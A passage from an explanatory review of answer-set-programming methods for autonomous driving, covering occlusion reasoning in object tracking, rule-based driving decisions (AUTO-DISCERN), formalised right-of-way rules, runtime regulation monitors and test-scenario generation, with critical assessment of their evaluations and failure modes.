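causesValue(hides_behind(T,O), visibility(T), not_visible, X) :- time(X).
```

The condition `poss` contains the overlap and visibility tests already described.

In these rules, T and O both stand for tracks. Because T needs a track, the system can remember only road users it has already seen. If a child is standing between two parked cars and the car has never seen them, the child has no track, so no rule can conclude that the child is there. Suchan and colleagues list a pedestrian appearing from between parked cars among their safety-critical episodes, but these rules don't predict one. Because O needs a track too, the system can infer that a cyclist is hidden behind a bus but not behind a wall or a hedge, unless the detector reports walls and hedges as objects.

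### A car passes behind a bus

Suchan and colleagues work through a street scene in which a car drives behind a bus. At frame 235 the system has tracks for six objects: three traffic lights, a person, the bus (track 12) and the car (track 13). The detector reports a person, a bus and four traffic lights, but no car.

The Kalman filter predicts that the car's box will span pixels 904 to 1085 horizontally. The detected bus spans pixels 8 to 1000, so it overlaps a little over half of the car's predicted width. But the IoU is only about 0.03 because the bus's box is about 17 times larger than the car's. The bus's track has an IoU of 0.88 with the same detection, so the tracker assigns the detection to the bus. The car's track then has no detection left to match and halts.

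Why did the car disappear? The person's predicted box begins at pixel 1111, beyond the car's right-hand edge, and the traffic lights are too high up. Only the bus overlaps the car, so the solver returns:

```
occurs_at(hides_behind(trk_13,trk_12),235)
```

The car's visibility changes to none and stays that way for 33 frames. At frame 268, the detector reports a car again. The solver could start a new track, at a penalty of 5, or resume the halted one, at a penalty of 1. It resumes track 13 and adds the event `unhides_from_behind(trk_13,trk_12)`. The system has kept the car's identity and recorded where the car was while it was hidden.

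In a busier scene, the same method produces a short list of who was hidden, behind whom and when. Person 34 goes behind person 16 at frame 283 and comes out at 293. Then person 37 goes behind person 34 at 296 and comes out at 311. An investigator could later use this list to find out who was out of view at frame 300, and why, without watching the video.

In the bus example, a missed detection was also possible at frame 235, because its only conditions are that the object was visible and that its track wasn't already interrupted. The code that Suchan and colleagues printed penalises neither explanation, so it doesn't show why the solver attributed the disappearance to the bus. The choice matters for safety because a car that the program classifies as undetected will never trigger the warning described below.

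The other problem arises when the hidden car reappears. In the printed rules, a detection with the right type and enough confidence can resume a halted track, even if it is nowhere near the bus. The system could therefore mistake a different car arriving on the far side of the street for the hidden one. *ASP-Driven Visual Commonsense* (Suchan, Bhatt and Monsen, 2025) gives a stricter rule, under which the new detection must overlap the object that blocked the view and lie within range of the track's estimated position.

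### Warning that somebody is about to reappear

Keeping track of a hidden car is useful to a driver mainly because the car may come out again in an awkward place. In the other worked example, from 2019, one car turns left and covers another at frame 179. These rules, in simplified form, look ahead:

```
anticipate(unhides_from_behind(H,O), T) :- now < T,
    holds_at(hidden_by(H,O), now),
    topology(proper_part, H, O),
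    movement(moves_out_of, H, O, T).
warning(hidden_entity_in_front(H,T)) :-
    T - now < anticipation_threshold,
    anticipate(unhides_from_behind(H,_), T),
    position(in_front, interpolated_pos(H,T)).
```

The first rule applies when H is hidden by O, H's predicted box lies wholly inside O's box, and H's movement will carry it out at time T. A further rule works out where H will be by adding its movement per frame, multiplied by the number of frames. If that place is in front of the car, and T is soon enough, the second rule produces a warning. In the example, the program expects the hidden car at frame 202, at pixel position (738, 495). The car's control software could use the warning to slow down. (Both published versions of the position rule use the sideways movement for the vertical coordinate as well. This is presumably a misprint, because the printed prediction is 107 pixels across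 from the car's last listed box and only 24 down.)

The prediction assumes that a hidden road user keeps the same speed, which is reasonable for about a second and less so after that. If a cyclist stops behind a van, the Kalman filter keeps moving the cyclist's predicted box until it slides out from behind the van. The box then no longer lies inside the van's, so the first rule fails and the warning stops, even though the cyclist is still there and may be about to set off. The program still has the fact `hidden_by(cyclist, van)`, so a more cautious programmer could write a rule that warns for as long as that fact holds. That rule would also produce many warnings about people who don't intend to move.

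The prediction also comes without a margin of error. The program gives one frame and one point, whether the object disappeared a moment ago or three seconds ago. Suchan and colleagues call their handling of uncertainty naive and suggest probabilistic versions of answer set programming as a remedy.

### How much did it improve tracking?

Suchan and colleagues compared the full system with a version that had no abduction, on KITTI and on two sets of pedestrian videos from the MOT Challenge. The main score is multi-object tracking accuracy, or MOTA:

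MOTA = 1 − (misses + false positives + identity switches) / annotated boxes

A miss is a real object that has no track in a given frame, and a false positive is a track that matches no real object. An identity switch happens when a real object's track number changes, for example when a cyclist comes out from behind a van and gets a new number.

| Dataset | Frames | Objects | MOTA without abduction | MOTA with abduction | Change in misses | Change in false positives | Change in identity switches |
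|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cars | 8,008 | 636 | 45.72% | 50.5% | −743 | +526 | −932 |
| KITTI, pedestrians | 8,008 | 167 | 28.71% | 32.57% | −642 | +638 | −424 |
| MOT 2017 | 5,316 | 546 | 41.4% | 46.2% | −5,743 | +318 | +21 |
| MOT 2020 | 8,931 | 2,332 | 49.5% | 50.7% | +5,898 | −1,151 | −18,902 |

Accuracy rose on every dataset, but for different reasons. For KITTI cars, identity switches fell by 85 per cent, from 1,097 to 165, which is the result closest to the original idea. Based on a total of roughly 24,000 annotated car boxes, inferred from the scores, the drop in switches added about 3.9 points of MOTA and the drop in misses added 3.1, while extra false positives removed 2.2. The false positives may come from tracks that the system kept for cars that had gone. The boxes fitted slightly less well than before. The share of cars that the system followed for most of their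 time on screen hardly changed, from 23.04 to 23.23 per cent, and the share that it mostly lost rose by about one point.

For KITTI pedestrians, the changes in misses and false positives almost cancelled out, so nearly all the gain came from fewer identity switches. On MOT 2017, the whole improvement came from fewer misses, while identity switches rose slightly and tracks broke up more often. The higher score on that dataset therefore does not show that the system got better at recognising people after a gap.

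The paper attributes the small gain on MOT 2020 to the camera angle. Those videos show crowds from slightly above, where people rarely disappear completely behind one another, so abduction had fewer tracks to correct. The paper's figures don't fit this explanation very well, since identity switches fell by more than half. The gain was small because misses went up, and because even 18,902 switches are a small fraction of more than a million annotated boxes.

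### What the comparison leaves out

The version without abduction was a very simple tracker. It ignored the appearance of objects, and in the form that Suchan and colleagues published in 2025, a track with no matching detection ends. Almost any kind of memory would improve on that. Testing the value of the logic would require a comparison with a tracker that keeps every lost track for, say, thirty frames and then looks for a match nearby, without reasoning about what hid the object. Suchan and colleagues didn't report one, so it is unclear how much of the 4.8-point gain on KITTI cars came from that reasoning and how much from simply keeping lost tracks.

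The choice of detector affected the score more than abduction did. With abduction, the system scored 50.5 per cent on KITTI cars using YOLOv3, 37.96 per cent using Faster R-CNN and 30.63 per cent using SSD. The gap of almost 20 points between the best and worst detectors is about four times the gain from abduction.

They also scored the system on the benchmarks' training scenes, because those have public annotations. This is less serious than it would be for a neural tracker, because the rules were not learned from those scenes. But people chose the confidence thresholds, overlap thresholds and penalties by hand, and could have adjusted them until the system scored well on these particular videos. The scores also can't be ranked directly against results on the hidden test scenes.

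Suchan and colleagues wanted their system to explain and anticipate events, and said in 2019 that "improving tracking is not the aim of our research". MOTA measures neither explanation nor anticipation. A tracker can be wrong about why the car behind the bus vanished and still lose no points if it gives the car its old number back. To check the explanations, people would have to watch the videos and mark which road users were hidden behind which objects, and the published evaluations include no such check.

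The warnings had even less testing. They were demonstrated on chosen examples, with no count of how often a hidden road user reappeared at about the predicted time and place, how often one appeared without a warning, or how often no one appeared after a warning. The list of six dangerous situations comes from a study of everyday driving and from German insurers' accident research. It includes sudden stops, blocked lanes and people getting out of parked vehicles, but only the entry for hidden road users has a worked warning rule. In 2020, Suchan and colleagues were developing a dataset built around this sort of commonsense explanation. The 2025 evaluation covers tracking accuracy and people's judgements of symmetry in photographs, but not the warnings.

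Automotive Testing Technology International reported that the method enables vehicles to show why they made a particular decision, such as braking suddenly, but the experiments in the journal article did not test this. The system interpreted recorded video, and no car braked or otherwise acted on its warnings.

### How many objects can it handle?

In their discussion of results, the 2019 and 2021 papers both state that the system can handle up to 20 objects at 30 frames per second, but their measurements show a lower capacity.

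| Tracks | Frames per second | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.86 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 31.89 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 16.11 | 0.062 |
| 50 | 1.95 | 0.512 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 3.996 |

These figures come from artificial scenes processed on a desktop computer with a six-core processor and a powerful graphics card. The ten-track figure agrees with the papers' statement that the system runs at more than 30 frames per second for up to ten heavily overlapping tracks. The system might process 20 well-separated objects faster than the 20 in the table, because fewer of them could be hiding one another, but the papers don't measure this. Based on the published evidence, the limit for 30 frames per second is about ten objects.

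Above that, processing time rises steeply. Each frame takes nearly eight times as long with 100 tracks as with 50, because every track might match any detection of the same type and might be behind any other track.

On KITTI, the abduction step ran at 33.9 frames per second with YOLOv3, which is fast enough for driving, but the scores imply an average of only about three annotated cars per frame. MOT 2020 has more than 120 people per frame, of whom the system found about half. Suchan and colleagues reported no speed for that dataset, but the artificial scenes suggest that such a frame would take between half a second and four seconds. A city-centre scene would fall between these extremes, and a car could reduce the computation by reasoning only about objects near its path.

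### What other trackers do about hidden objects

Tracking has improved a lot since 2019, mostly without using logic. *LiAM-SAM*, a 2026 tracking paper, credits DeepSORT with adding a memory of what each object looks like, ByteTrack with using low-confidence detections that earlier trackers threw away, and OC-SORT with better motion estimates. ByteTrack's approach helps track partly hidden people, because detections tend to have low confidence when only a person's head and shoulders are visible.

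Some recent trackers deal with overlap directly. *FC-Track* (Ju, Zhao and Namiki, 2026) looks for mix-ups between overlapping objects after the matching step and corrects them before they spread to later frames. It scored 81.73 per cent on the MOT 2017 test scenes and 77.52 per cent on those of MOT 2020. The gap between 81.73 and the 46.2 per cent that abduction reached isn't a fair measure of the two ideas, because the scenes differ and Suchan and colleagues used the older detections supplied with MOT 2017, with which their system missed nearly half of the people. Still, nobody today would choose the 2019 system for its accuracy. Like the older system, FC-Track is slow in crowds, running at 0.6 frames per second on MOT 2020.

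*Tracking the Unseen* (2026) reports that even trackers with a memory for appearance struggle to preserve an object's identity when it is completely hidden for a long time, and attributes this weakness to every stage from detection to re-identification. *Occlusion-Aware SORT* (2026) adds an estimate of how much each object is covered, but it focuses on the present moment and still fails when crowding makes the bounding boxes inaccurate. These limits leave room for a method that records why an object vanished, but this literature does not yet directly compare logical rules with learned memory for that purpose.

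*VP-EVT* (October 2026) takes a different approach to the same gap. Its robot follows a person through a crowd and represents that person's position as a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped spread of probability around a best guess. While a passer-by blocks the view, the estimate keeps moving and the spread widens, which supplies the margin of error that the warning rule lacks. The robot also tracks the passer-by, but it doesn't produce a plain statement of the event, such as "behind the bus since frame 235". A car could reasonably use both methods, with the distribution used to decide how much room to leave and the event used to explain to a passenger or an investigator why the car slowed down.

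### Later versions, and the driver who wasn't looking

The group's 2025 framework is openly released and works with newer detectors, and the group was then working on integrating it into real autonomous-driving infrastructure. Its simplest tracker, which doesn't reason about hiding, runs at over 200 frames per second, including the time clingo takes. Adding hiding events slows it but raises MOTA on MOT 2017 from 41.4 to 46.2 per cent, the same scores as in 2019. A further version by Monsen, Suchan and Bhatt compares the appearance of objects, ranks the possible explanations and learns the weights from data. It reached 62.0 per cent on a validation portion of MOT 2017. This gain is much larger than the original gain from abduction, although the scenes aren't quite the same and the published total doesn't separate the contributions of appearance, ranking and learned weights.

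*Assessing Drivers' Situation Awareness in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Suchan and Osterloh, 2023) deals with road users that the car's sensors detect but the driver has missed. It examines the moment when an automated car asks its driver to take over, for which earlier studies recommend allowing at least seven to ten seconds. An eye-tracker estimates which vehicles the driver has looked at, and the system adds these to a model of what the driver believes. When the driver looks away from a vehicle, a Kalman filter updates that vehicle's position in the model by assuming constant speed, as it did for the car behind the bus. Clingo then works out the scene as the driver is assumed to picture it.

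Their example is a motorway lane that ends at roadworks. The driver has to change lane, so the program lists the gaps between vehicles that the driver knows about and finds two that are suitable. Another module compares what the driver is presumed to know with the sensor data, ranks the differences, and directs the driver's attention to the most important thing they have missed. The researchers connected the system to two driving simulators and a real car, and the reasoning ran at about 30 cycles per second with up to 20 other vehicles. The same speed was claimed in 2019, but this problem is easier because the program receives each vehicle with a known identity and doesn't have to match boxes to tracks.

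The weak point is the model of the driver, which assumes that after glancing at a vehicle, people keep picturing it moving smoothly at constant speed. Suchan and Osterloh were still studying how well the model matches what drivers have in mind, and had not yet measured whether the system helps drivers take over more safely.

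## Can written rules decide what the car does, or check what it did?

The Bremen and Örebro system can warn that a hidden car is about to reappear, but other software has to decide whether to brake. AUTO-DISCERN, the Dallas group's system, uses rules to make that kind of decision. Researchers elsewhere have written traffic rules in much the same language for the more modest purpose of checking what a car did or setting up tests for it.

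### From a scene to an action

Kothawade and colleagues designed AUTO-DISCERN to work from one picture of the scene per second. Neural networks label the objects in the picture, and s(CASP) receives these labels and the sensor readings as facts. The fact `self_lane(1,7)`, for example, means the car is in lane 1 at time step 7. Other facts give the car's speed, the layout of the lanes, the signs and lights, the type and position of each object, and the paths a learned model predicts for the car and everyone around it.

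The navigation system adds an intent, a short-term goal such as staying in the lane or turning left. The rules derive an action from the facts and the intent: accelerate, brake, cruise, change lane or turn. They don't set the steering angle or brake pressure, which Kothawade and colleagues regard as the easy part for a machine.

The group drew its 35 rules from driving manuals, the KITTI videos and its own knowledge of driving, and sorted them by action. For example, a "brake" rule requires the car to brake at a four-way junction without signals unless it arrived first. A "turn right" rule allows it to turn on a green light if its predicted path doesn't cross anyone else's.

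### Steering around a fallen branch

These are the rules for moving one lane to the left, with shortened names:

```
select(left,T) :- reason(left,T), not ab(left,T), not unsafe(left,T).
reason(left,T) :- self_lane(L,T), obstacle_ahead(L,20,Type,T),
    cannot_drive_over(Type), can_swerve_around(Type).
reason(left,T) :- intent(stay_in_leftmost_lane,T).
unsafe(left,T) :- not left_lane_clear(T).
```

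Under the default rule in the top line, the car changes lane if there is a reason to, unless something is abnormal or the move is unsafe. The two `reason` rules cover an obstacle within 20 metres and a navigation instruction to be on the left, perhaps for a coming turn. Motor vehicles do not count as obstacles here.

Suppose a branch lies 15 metres ahead. The car can't drive over it but can swerve around it, so it has a reason to move left. A plastic bag would give it no such reason, assuming somebody has listed bags as safe to drive over. If a van is in the left lane, the program can't prove `left_lane_clear`, so it treats the move as unsafe and drops it. The rule for braking still applies, so the car brakes.

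Each action has its own exceptions. The car may not accelerate if it is above the speed limit, if its lane isn't clear for the next 10 metres, or if the light is red.

### An 85 limit in the middle of a city

The rule that takes the lower of the posted limit and a reasonable speed for the surroundings looks like this:

```
max_speed(Place,S) :- reasonable_speed(Place,R), posted_limit(Place,P),
    minimum(R,P,S), not abnormal(Place,S).
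```

If the vision software reads a 35 sign as 85, but the programmer has set 40 as a reasonable city speed, the car's maximum is 40, only 5 over the real limit.

The rule protects only against misreadings that are too high, and it does not catch all of those. If the software reads a motorway's 65 as 35, the rule again uses the lower number, and the car slows down among much faster traffic. If the software reads a 25 as 35, the rule does not catch the error, because 35 is a reasonable speed in a city. If the software misses the sign, there is no `posted_limit` fact, and the rule produces no maximum. The programmer would need another rule for roads with no visible sign.

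Kothawade and colleagues propose a similar remedy for the Tesla that apparently mistook a reflection on a barrier for a lane marking. The car's radar had detected the barrier on the left. Their rule gives the car a reason to move right whenever a sensor measures something on the left within collision distance, regardless of the camera's output. They argue that the sensor should have priority because vision is more likely to be wrong. That priority was sensible for this barrier, but it is fixed, so a false radar echo would give the car the same reason to swerve.

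### What the tests covered

The group tested its rules on what it calls a large set of invented scenarios, and the paper illustrates three. In the first, the car has vehicles on every side and should brake. In the second, something suddenly enters the car's lane, and the car should change lane if it can and otherwise brake. In the third, the car's lane ends and it has to merge right, so it should slow down and give way.

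The real scenes are frames from KITTI that people annotated by hand. The timing results cover 24 frames, three from each of two scenes in each of four environments. The distances in the table show how far a car travels at 50 kilometres an hour while the program computes its decision.

| Environment | Mean time | Longest time | Distance in the mean time | Distance in the longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
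| City | 413 ms | 873 ms | 5.7 m | 12.1 m |
| Road | 285 ms | 635 ms | 4.0 m | 8.8 m |
| Residential | 127 ms | 657 ms | 1.8 m | 9.1 m |
| Campus | 106 ms | 469 ms | 1.5 m | 6.5 m |

The means are slightly lower than those of the listed frames (435 milliseconds for the city, for example), so they may include other frames. Kothawade and colleagues ran the program on an ordinary laptop processor, and a faster one would shorten the run times.

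They allow half a second for analysing each picture and half a second for the decision. Six of the 24 frames took longer than the half second allowed. Even when everything is on time, if a child runs into the road just after one picture, the next picture comes a second later, and the analysis and decision take another second. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres in those two seconds, before it begins to brake.

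The lane-change rule has the same problem. It applies only when an obstacle is within 20 metres, which is too short for a one-second cycle at city speeds, because the car covers that distance in 1.4 seconds. If the branch comes within range just after one picture, it is only 6 metres away at the next, and the car would reach it before the system has analysed that picture. The braking rule may well have stopped the car by then.

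These tests do not measure how well AUTO-DISCERN drives. In one KITTI scene, the program chose to slow to a stop before a busy merge and move left once the lane was clear, and in another it chose to wait for pedestrians before turning right. But a human was driving the recorded car and had already done the sensible thing. The tests were open-loop, so a bad decision by the program would have had no consequences. A person also annotated the scenes by hand, so the tests left out the errors a vision system would make.

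Kothawade and colleagues report, in two sentences, that AUTO-DISCERN decided correctly in every case they tried where a learned system had failed. They don't give the number of cases, name the learned system or describe the failures. If people also wrote the scene facts for these cases, the rules were given correct facts even where the learned system had failed by misreading a sign or missing a barrier. The selection also favours AUTO-DISCERN, because it leaves out every case that the learned system handled well and AUTO-DISCERN might not have.

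The Dallas group has since come to a similar view. Kimbrell and colleagues, whose 2026 paper has the same senior author as the 2021 paper, wrote that AUTO-DISCERN was never evaluated in a simulator and that its evaluations were "ad hoc". The 2021 paper had listed connecting the system to the CARLA driving simulator and a real vehicle as future work.

### Correct rules and correct inputs

The claim that correct rules and inputs guarantee correct decisions is true in the narrow sense that s(CASP) draws only conclusions that follow from its program, so the solver adds no mistakes. This assurance is useful because a neural network does not provide it. However, no solver can determine whether the rules themselves are correct for traffic.

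"Correct inputs" must also include correct predictions of paths, and nobody can know whether a prediction is correct until the pedestrian has crossed or stayed put. The scene facts may be right when the camera takes the picture but out of date when the decision arrives. Most seriously, the decision can be wrong because a fact is missing, even if every fact in the list is true.

The paper's own example of an explanation shows how. It is part of the justification tree for the merge, and it gives these reasons for moving left, from the top down:

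- Nothing shows that the lane change is ruled out, because the left lane is clear.
- The left lane is clear because there is no evidence that it isn't clear for a distance of 10.
- There is no such evidence because there is no evidence of an object in any class other than bicycle, bike, car or pedestrian.

The printed fragment stops there, before it deals with those four classes.

The lane-change rule is less cautious than it looks. It forbids the move unless the program can prove that the lane is clear, but the program treats a failure to find anything in the lane as that proof. If the detector misses a motorcycle in the left lane, the program concludes that the lane is clear and the car moves over.

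The rule for right turns has the same weakness. It blocks the turn if a person's predicted path crosses the car's. A pedestrian whom the detector missed has no predicted path, so the rule doesn't block the turn. The rule for red lights blocks acceleration only if the vision system reports the light.

In the extreme case, a car's object detector crashes and reports no objects. The rules then treat every lane as clear, with no crossing paths or red lights, so they restrict the car's movement least when it can't detect anything on the road.

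### How often do detectors miss things?

Detectors can miss large objects for a long time. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines a recorded scene in which the detector missed a vehicle directly ahead in the car's lane for 38 frames, or about 19 seconds at the two frames a second implied by the paper's other figures. If the vehicle isn't detected, the car has no reason to brake or change lanes to avoid it. Braking alone could have required the hardest braking on the paper's scale, while a gentle lane change would have been enough.

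Short gaps in detection can also matter. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found that in simulated motorway driving, over a quarter of runs ended in a collision when the perception system lost the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds. The controller treated the car as a new object when it reappeared, and braked too late. AUTO-DISCERN works from one picture a second, so a single missed detection leaves it without the object for at least a second.

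A program that had tracked the motorcycle before the detector lost it could remember it and keep treating the left lane as occupied, much as the Bremen and Örebro system does with a cyclist behind a van. This would work only for a limited time. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. Memory also can't help with a motorcycle that the car has never detected.

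### Asking for evidence of empty space

A more thorough repair would require the car to prove that the lane is empty, using the stricter of ASP's two negations. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, apply both negations to a bus at a railway crossing. They point out that if the sensors along the track are faulty and send nothing, a rule that relies on missing evidence lets the bus go. The Dallas group already had the tools for this repair, since Gupta, the senior author of AUTO-DISCERN, co-wrote the 2021 paper and s(CASP) can run both kinds of rule.

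The case in which the program simply doesn't know deserves a rule of its own. *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* (2014) repeats an older railway example in which one crosses if there is evidence of no train, waits if there is evidence of a train, and listens if there is neither. For a lane change, the rules might be:

```
move_left :- want_left, -occupied(left).
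stay      :- want_left, occupied(left).
look      :- want_left, not occupied(left), not -occupied(left).
```

In a car, looking could mean waiting for another scan, checking a second sensor or slowing down until a parked lorry no longer blocks the view.

The same example shows how an update can go wrong. After a train passes, the program should delete the fact that there is a train, which leads it to listen for another. If it instead records that there is no train, it will send people across even if another is coming. Similarly, when a car in the left lane speeds away, the program should delete the fact that the lane is occupied but not conclude that the lane is empty, because a motorcycle may have been following the car.

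A self-driving car can establish that a stretch of road is empty more easily than it can establish that no ambulance is present. When a lidar pulse passes over the road and bounces off something farther away, that is positive evidence that nothing solid was in its path. Many self-driving systems store this evidence in an occupancy grid, which divides the road into small cells and marks each as occupied, free or unknown. According to *Categorized Grid and Unknown Space Causes for LiDAR-based Dynamic Occupancy Grids* (2024), designers usually try hard not to miss an occupied cell and are more cautious about declaring a cell free.

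Such a grid would help with the motorcycle even if the object detector could not identify it, because the lidar would still get reflections from it and the grid would not mark the cells it occupies as free.

A cheaper repair keeps AUTO-DISCERN's reasoning but limits it to places the car can see. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) defines the hidden area as everything that is neither visible nor known to be occupied:

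H = (not O) ∩ (not V)

where O is the occupied space and V the visible space. A rule could then accept the absence of a detected object as grounds for calling a lane clear only if the whole stretch of lane lies in V. This would stop the car from moving into a space behind a lorry. It would do nothing about a detector that fails to recognise a motorcycle in plain view.

Cells go unmarked because of rain, distance or a dirty sensor, and a car that needs every cell to be free may never find a gap in heavy traffic. A system that accepts obstacles too readily can also make the car brake for ones that don't exist. One phantom object in the 2026 analysis lasted 24 frames and called for braking of 1.46 metres per second squared. That is mild, but over 12 seconds it would slow the car by 17.5 metres per second, or 63 kilometres an hour.

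If the lidar reports that the left lane is free but the camera reports a car in it, the program might reach no decision, as with two conflicting speed signs. This is because s(CASP) automatically forbids `occupied(left)` and `-occupied(left)` from both being true. The programmer can avoid the problem by recording the reports under separate names, such as `lidar_free` and `camera_occupied`, and adding a rule for what to do when they disagree.

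### Right of way in California

Karimi and Duggirala (2020), in *Formalizing traffic rules for uncontrolled intersections*, wrote rules for both driving and judging drivers. They translated the sections of California's driver handbook on junctions without stop or yield signs into about 150 lines of clingo. A driver must yield first to anyone already in the junction, then to anyone who arrived earlier, and, if two arrive together, to the one on the right. At a T-junction, traffic on the through road goes first.

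In the translation, they had to settle details that the handbook leaves open. They defined "on the right" as an angle between 30 and 150 degrees, and had to choose how close together two arrivals must be to count as simultaneous. The handbook doesn't explain what yielding means at this kind of junction, so they defined it as stopping and gave each rule its own condition for when the wait ends. For instance, a driver who yields to somebody inside the junction need stop only if their paths overlap.

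With those choices made, a violation has an exact definition. Vehicle V breaks a rule at time T + 1 if

P_T ⊨ mustStopToYield(V) and P_{T+1} ⊨ entered(V)

where P_T is the program with all the events up to time T. In words, V had to stop and went in anyway.

Karimi and Duggirala also used the rules to control traffic in CARLA. The simulator's own controller lets vehicles through such junctions one at a time, while theirs lets several go at once if their paths don't conflict. With 120 vehicles on the map, the simulation ran at about 40 frames a second on a laptop, partly because the rules run only when something new happens, such as an arrival. They judged the result by watching it, and didn't count how often the rules and the handbook differ on whether a vehicle must stop. They point out that legal authorities would have to settle what the handbook means. The program also assumes that drivers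 signal honestly and never reverse in the junction.

When four cars reach a crossroads at the same moment, one from each direction, each has another car on its right. Under the printed rules, all four must stop, and each must wait until the car on its right has entered. Nothing in those rules breaks the tie, which human drivers settle with a wave. The program could still judge what the cars did, since it would report whoever moved first, but if it were driving them, it would leave all four waiting indefinitely.

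AUTO-DISCERN's published examples include only one rule for the four-way junction, which is to brake unless the car arrived first. This may partly explain the difference between a catalogue of 35 rules and 150 lines for one type of junction. It also casts doubt on the idea that driving takes relatively few rules.

### Checking a car ten times a second

Klampfl and Wotawa (2024), in *Leveraging Answer Set Programming for Continuous Monitoring, Fault Detection, and Explanation*, built a monitor meant to run while the car is driving. Its rules come from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems. For example, a driver may activate the system only on suitable roads and at up to 60 kilometres an hour, or 130 if the system can also bring the car to safety by itself. Every tenth of a second, clingo receives the speed and position of the car and nearby vehicles, and derives a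 named fault for each requirement the car isn't meeting.

The rules passed all 41 of their unit tests, many of which used values right at a limit, such as 59.999 and 60.001 kilometres an hour. Limits are easy to get slightly wrong. One printed version of the speeding rule flags a car travelling at exactly the limit, while another flags only cars above it. Klampfl and Wotawa then generated 977 variations of 29 scenarios and ran each with four experimental controllers, making 3,908 simulations. The table counts every tenth of a second in which the monitor reported a fault.

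| Controller | Speeding | Not stopping | Not avoiding a collision | Not adapting speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation model | 78 | 10,705 | 14,082 | 222,306 |
| Reference driver | 63 | 23,374 | 10,789 | 37,211 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 59 | 12,904 | 5,346 | 3,804 |
| Fuzzy safety model | 76 | 9,889 | 16,694 | 141,892 |

Speeding is rare because only one scenario had speed limits. The last column mostly concerns following too closely, and it varies widely, from about 23 seconds per run for the regulation model to 0.4 seconds for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published formal model of safe driving. Oddly, the controller based on the regulation's own performance requirements did worst on this part of the regulation. The controller may be poor, as these are preliminary versions, or the rules may be stricter than the regulation's drafters intended. The counts can't show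 which, because nobody independently labelled the true violations.

Some of the reported faults are doubtful. When another car cuts in, the monitor reports a fault until the gap is restored, even though the monitored car has at first done nothing wrong. The rules for stopping and avoiding collisions contain conditions such as `not stoppingInitiated`. The controllers send no signal when they begin to stop, so this condition always holds, and a car that is already braking can be recorded as failing to stop. Klampfl and Wotawa say that some of these faults might disappear with better controllers that report what they are doing.

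AUTO-DISCERN uses the same kind of reasoning to conclude that the left lane is clear, so a missing object can lead to a crash. Here, a missing signal leads to a false alarm in a log.

The simulator gave the monitor perfect information about the other vehicles. On a road, the monitor would depend on sensors. Klampfl and Wotawa leave noisy signals and real-time performance in a vehicle for later work, along with using the reported faults to change what the car does.

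### Writing the tests

ASP can also generate traffic scenarios for testing a car built by someone else. A programmer describes how a scenario begins and ends, and the solver finds a way to get from one to the other. In *Traffic Scenario Logic* (2024), for example, an overtaking scenario begins with one car behind another and a third coming the other way. It must end with the car that was behind now in front and back in its own lane.

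ROADLOGIC turns such plans into complete simulations. Bartocci and colleagues use clingo to plan the vehicles' moves on a grid whose cells are one metre long and one lane wide, choosing a speed and lane for each vehicle at each time step. General rules forbid collisions and closely spaced lane changes. A separate motion planner then converts the plan into smooth, physically possible driving. Finally, a monitor rejects the finished simulation if it doesn't match the original description. This check is needed because a plan that works on the grid can fail once the vehicles have realistic steering and acceleration.

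Bartocci and colleagues wrote seven descriptions, including following, overtaking and dodging a parked car, and generated ten simulations from each. All 70 matched their descriptions, and most took minutes or less to produce. The ten simulations from each description tended to be very similar, because the solver, clingo, usually made a new plan by changing the last step of the old one. When the researchers randomized the starting distances and other settings, the simulations varied much more, but some no longer matched their descriptions and others could not be generated within the time limit. An overtake in which the slower car had to keep its lane was especially hard to generate.

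One simulation met every condition for overtaking without being an overtake. The first car started behind the second, moved left and ended up in front of it in the same lane, as the description required. But the second car had also moved left, because the description did not require it to stay in its lane. The researchers added that requirement. They present the case as a useful discovery, since one purpose of testing is to find behaviour that nobody thought of. If the same gap had been in the rules that control a car, it might have been discovered on a real road.

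### Why checking needs less

A program that only checks driving can be useful with a single rule, such as the speed limit. It won't misjudge junctions, because it has no rules for them. A program that drives has to produce an action every second, wherever the car is, including at a crossroads where three other cars have arrived at the same time. It has to choose when several actions are allowed and find one when none seems to be. Kimbrell and colleagues prefer their own approach, which uses rules to correct an existing system, partly because they say AUTO-DISCERN needs a large collection of rules to represent all possible driving decisions and scenarios. In 2021 the group had been confident that a short catalogue would be enough.

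Checkers also have more time, at least when they work on recordings or prepare tests. ROADLOGIC can take minutes on a scene that lasts seconds. An investigator who applies the Californian rules to a collision can rewatch the video, check footage from other cameras, and add the motorcycle that the car's detector missed.

A monitor inside a moving car loses most of these advantages. It has to keep up with the traffic, and if it can apply the brakes, its false alarms cause sudden stops in front of other people. If it relies on the same detector as the car, it also repeats the detector's mistakes. Its rule for avoiding collisions applies only when an object is in the lane, so it reports no fault for a vehicle the detector has missed, however close that vehicle is. To catch such errors, the monitor needs other evidence, such as a second sensor or the movements of the surrounding traffic.

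## Can the behaviour of other drivers correct what the car sees?

Other drivers often see things that a car's own detector has missed, and their reactions reveal them. If several cars cross a junction in front of you, your light is probably red, whatever colour it appears to be. If one car after another pulls out of a lane at the same spot, something is probably blocking the lane there. The Dallas group turned these two inferences into rules that correct a car's vision software. Kimbrell published the first results in February 2025 and, with colleagues, the full system in January 2026.

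The second inference can reveal an obstacle that the car has never seen, because a group of other cars is swerving around it. The Bremen and Örebro system can't do this, since it remembers a hidden road user only if it has already seen them. *People as Sensors* (2017) proposed the same idea for hidden pedestrians, using data from people driving in a simulator. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) extended it to several drivers at once and tested it on recordings of a crowded junction without signals. Both methods learn from data how drivers react to what they see, whereas the Dallas group writes the reactions by hand.

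### From camera images to a group of cars

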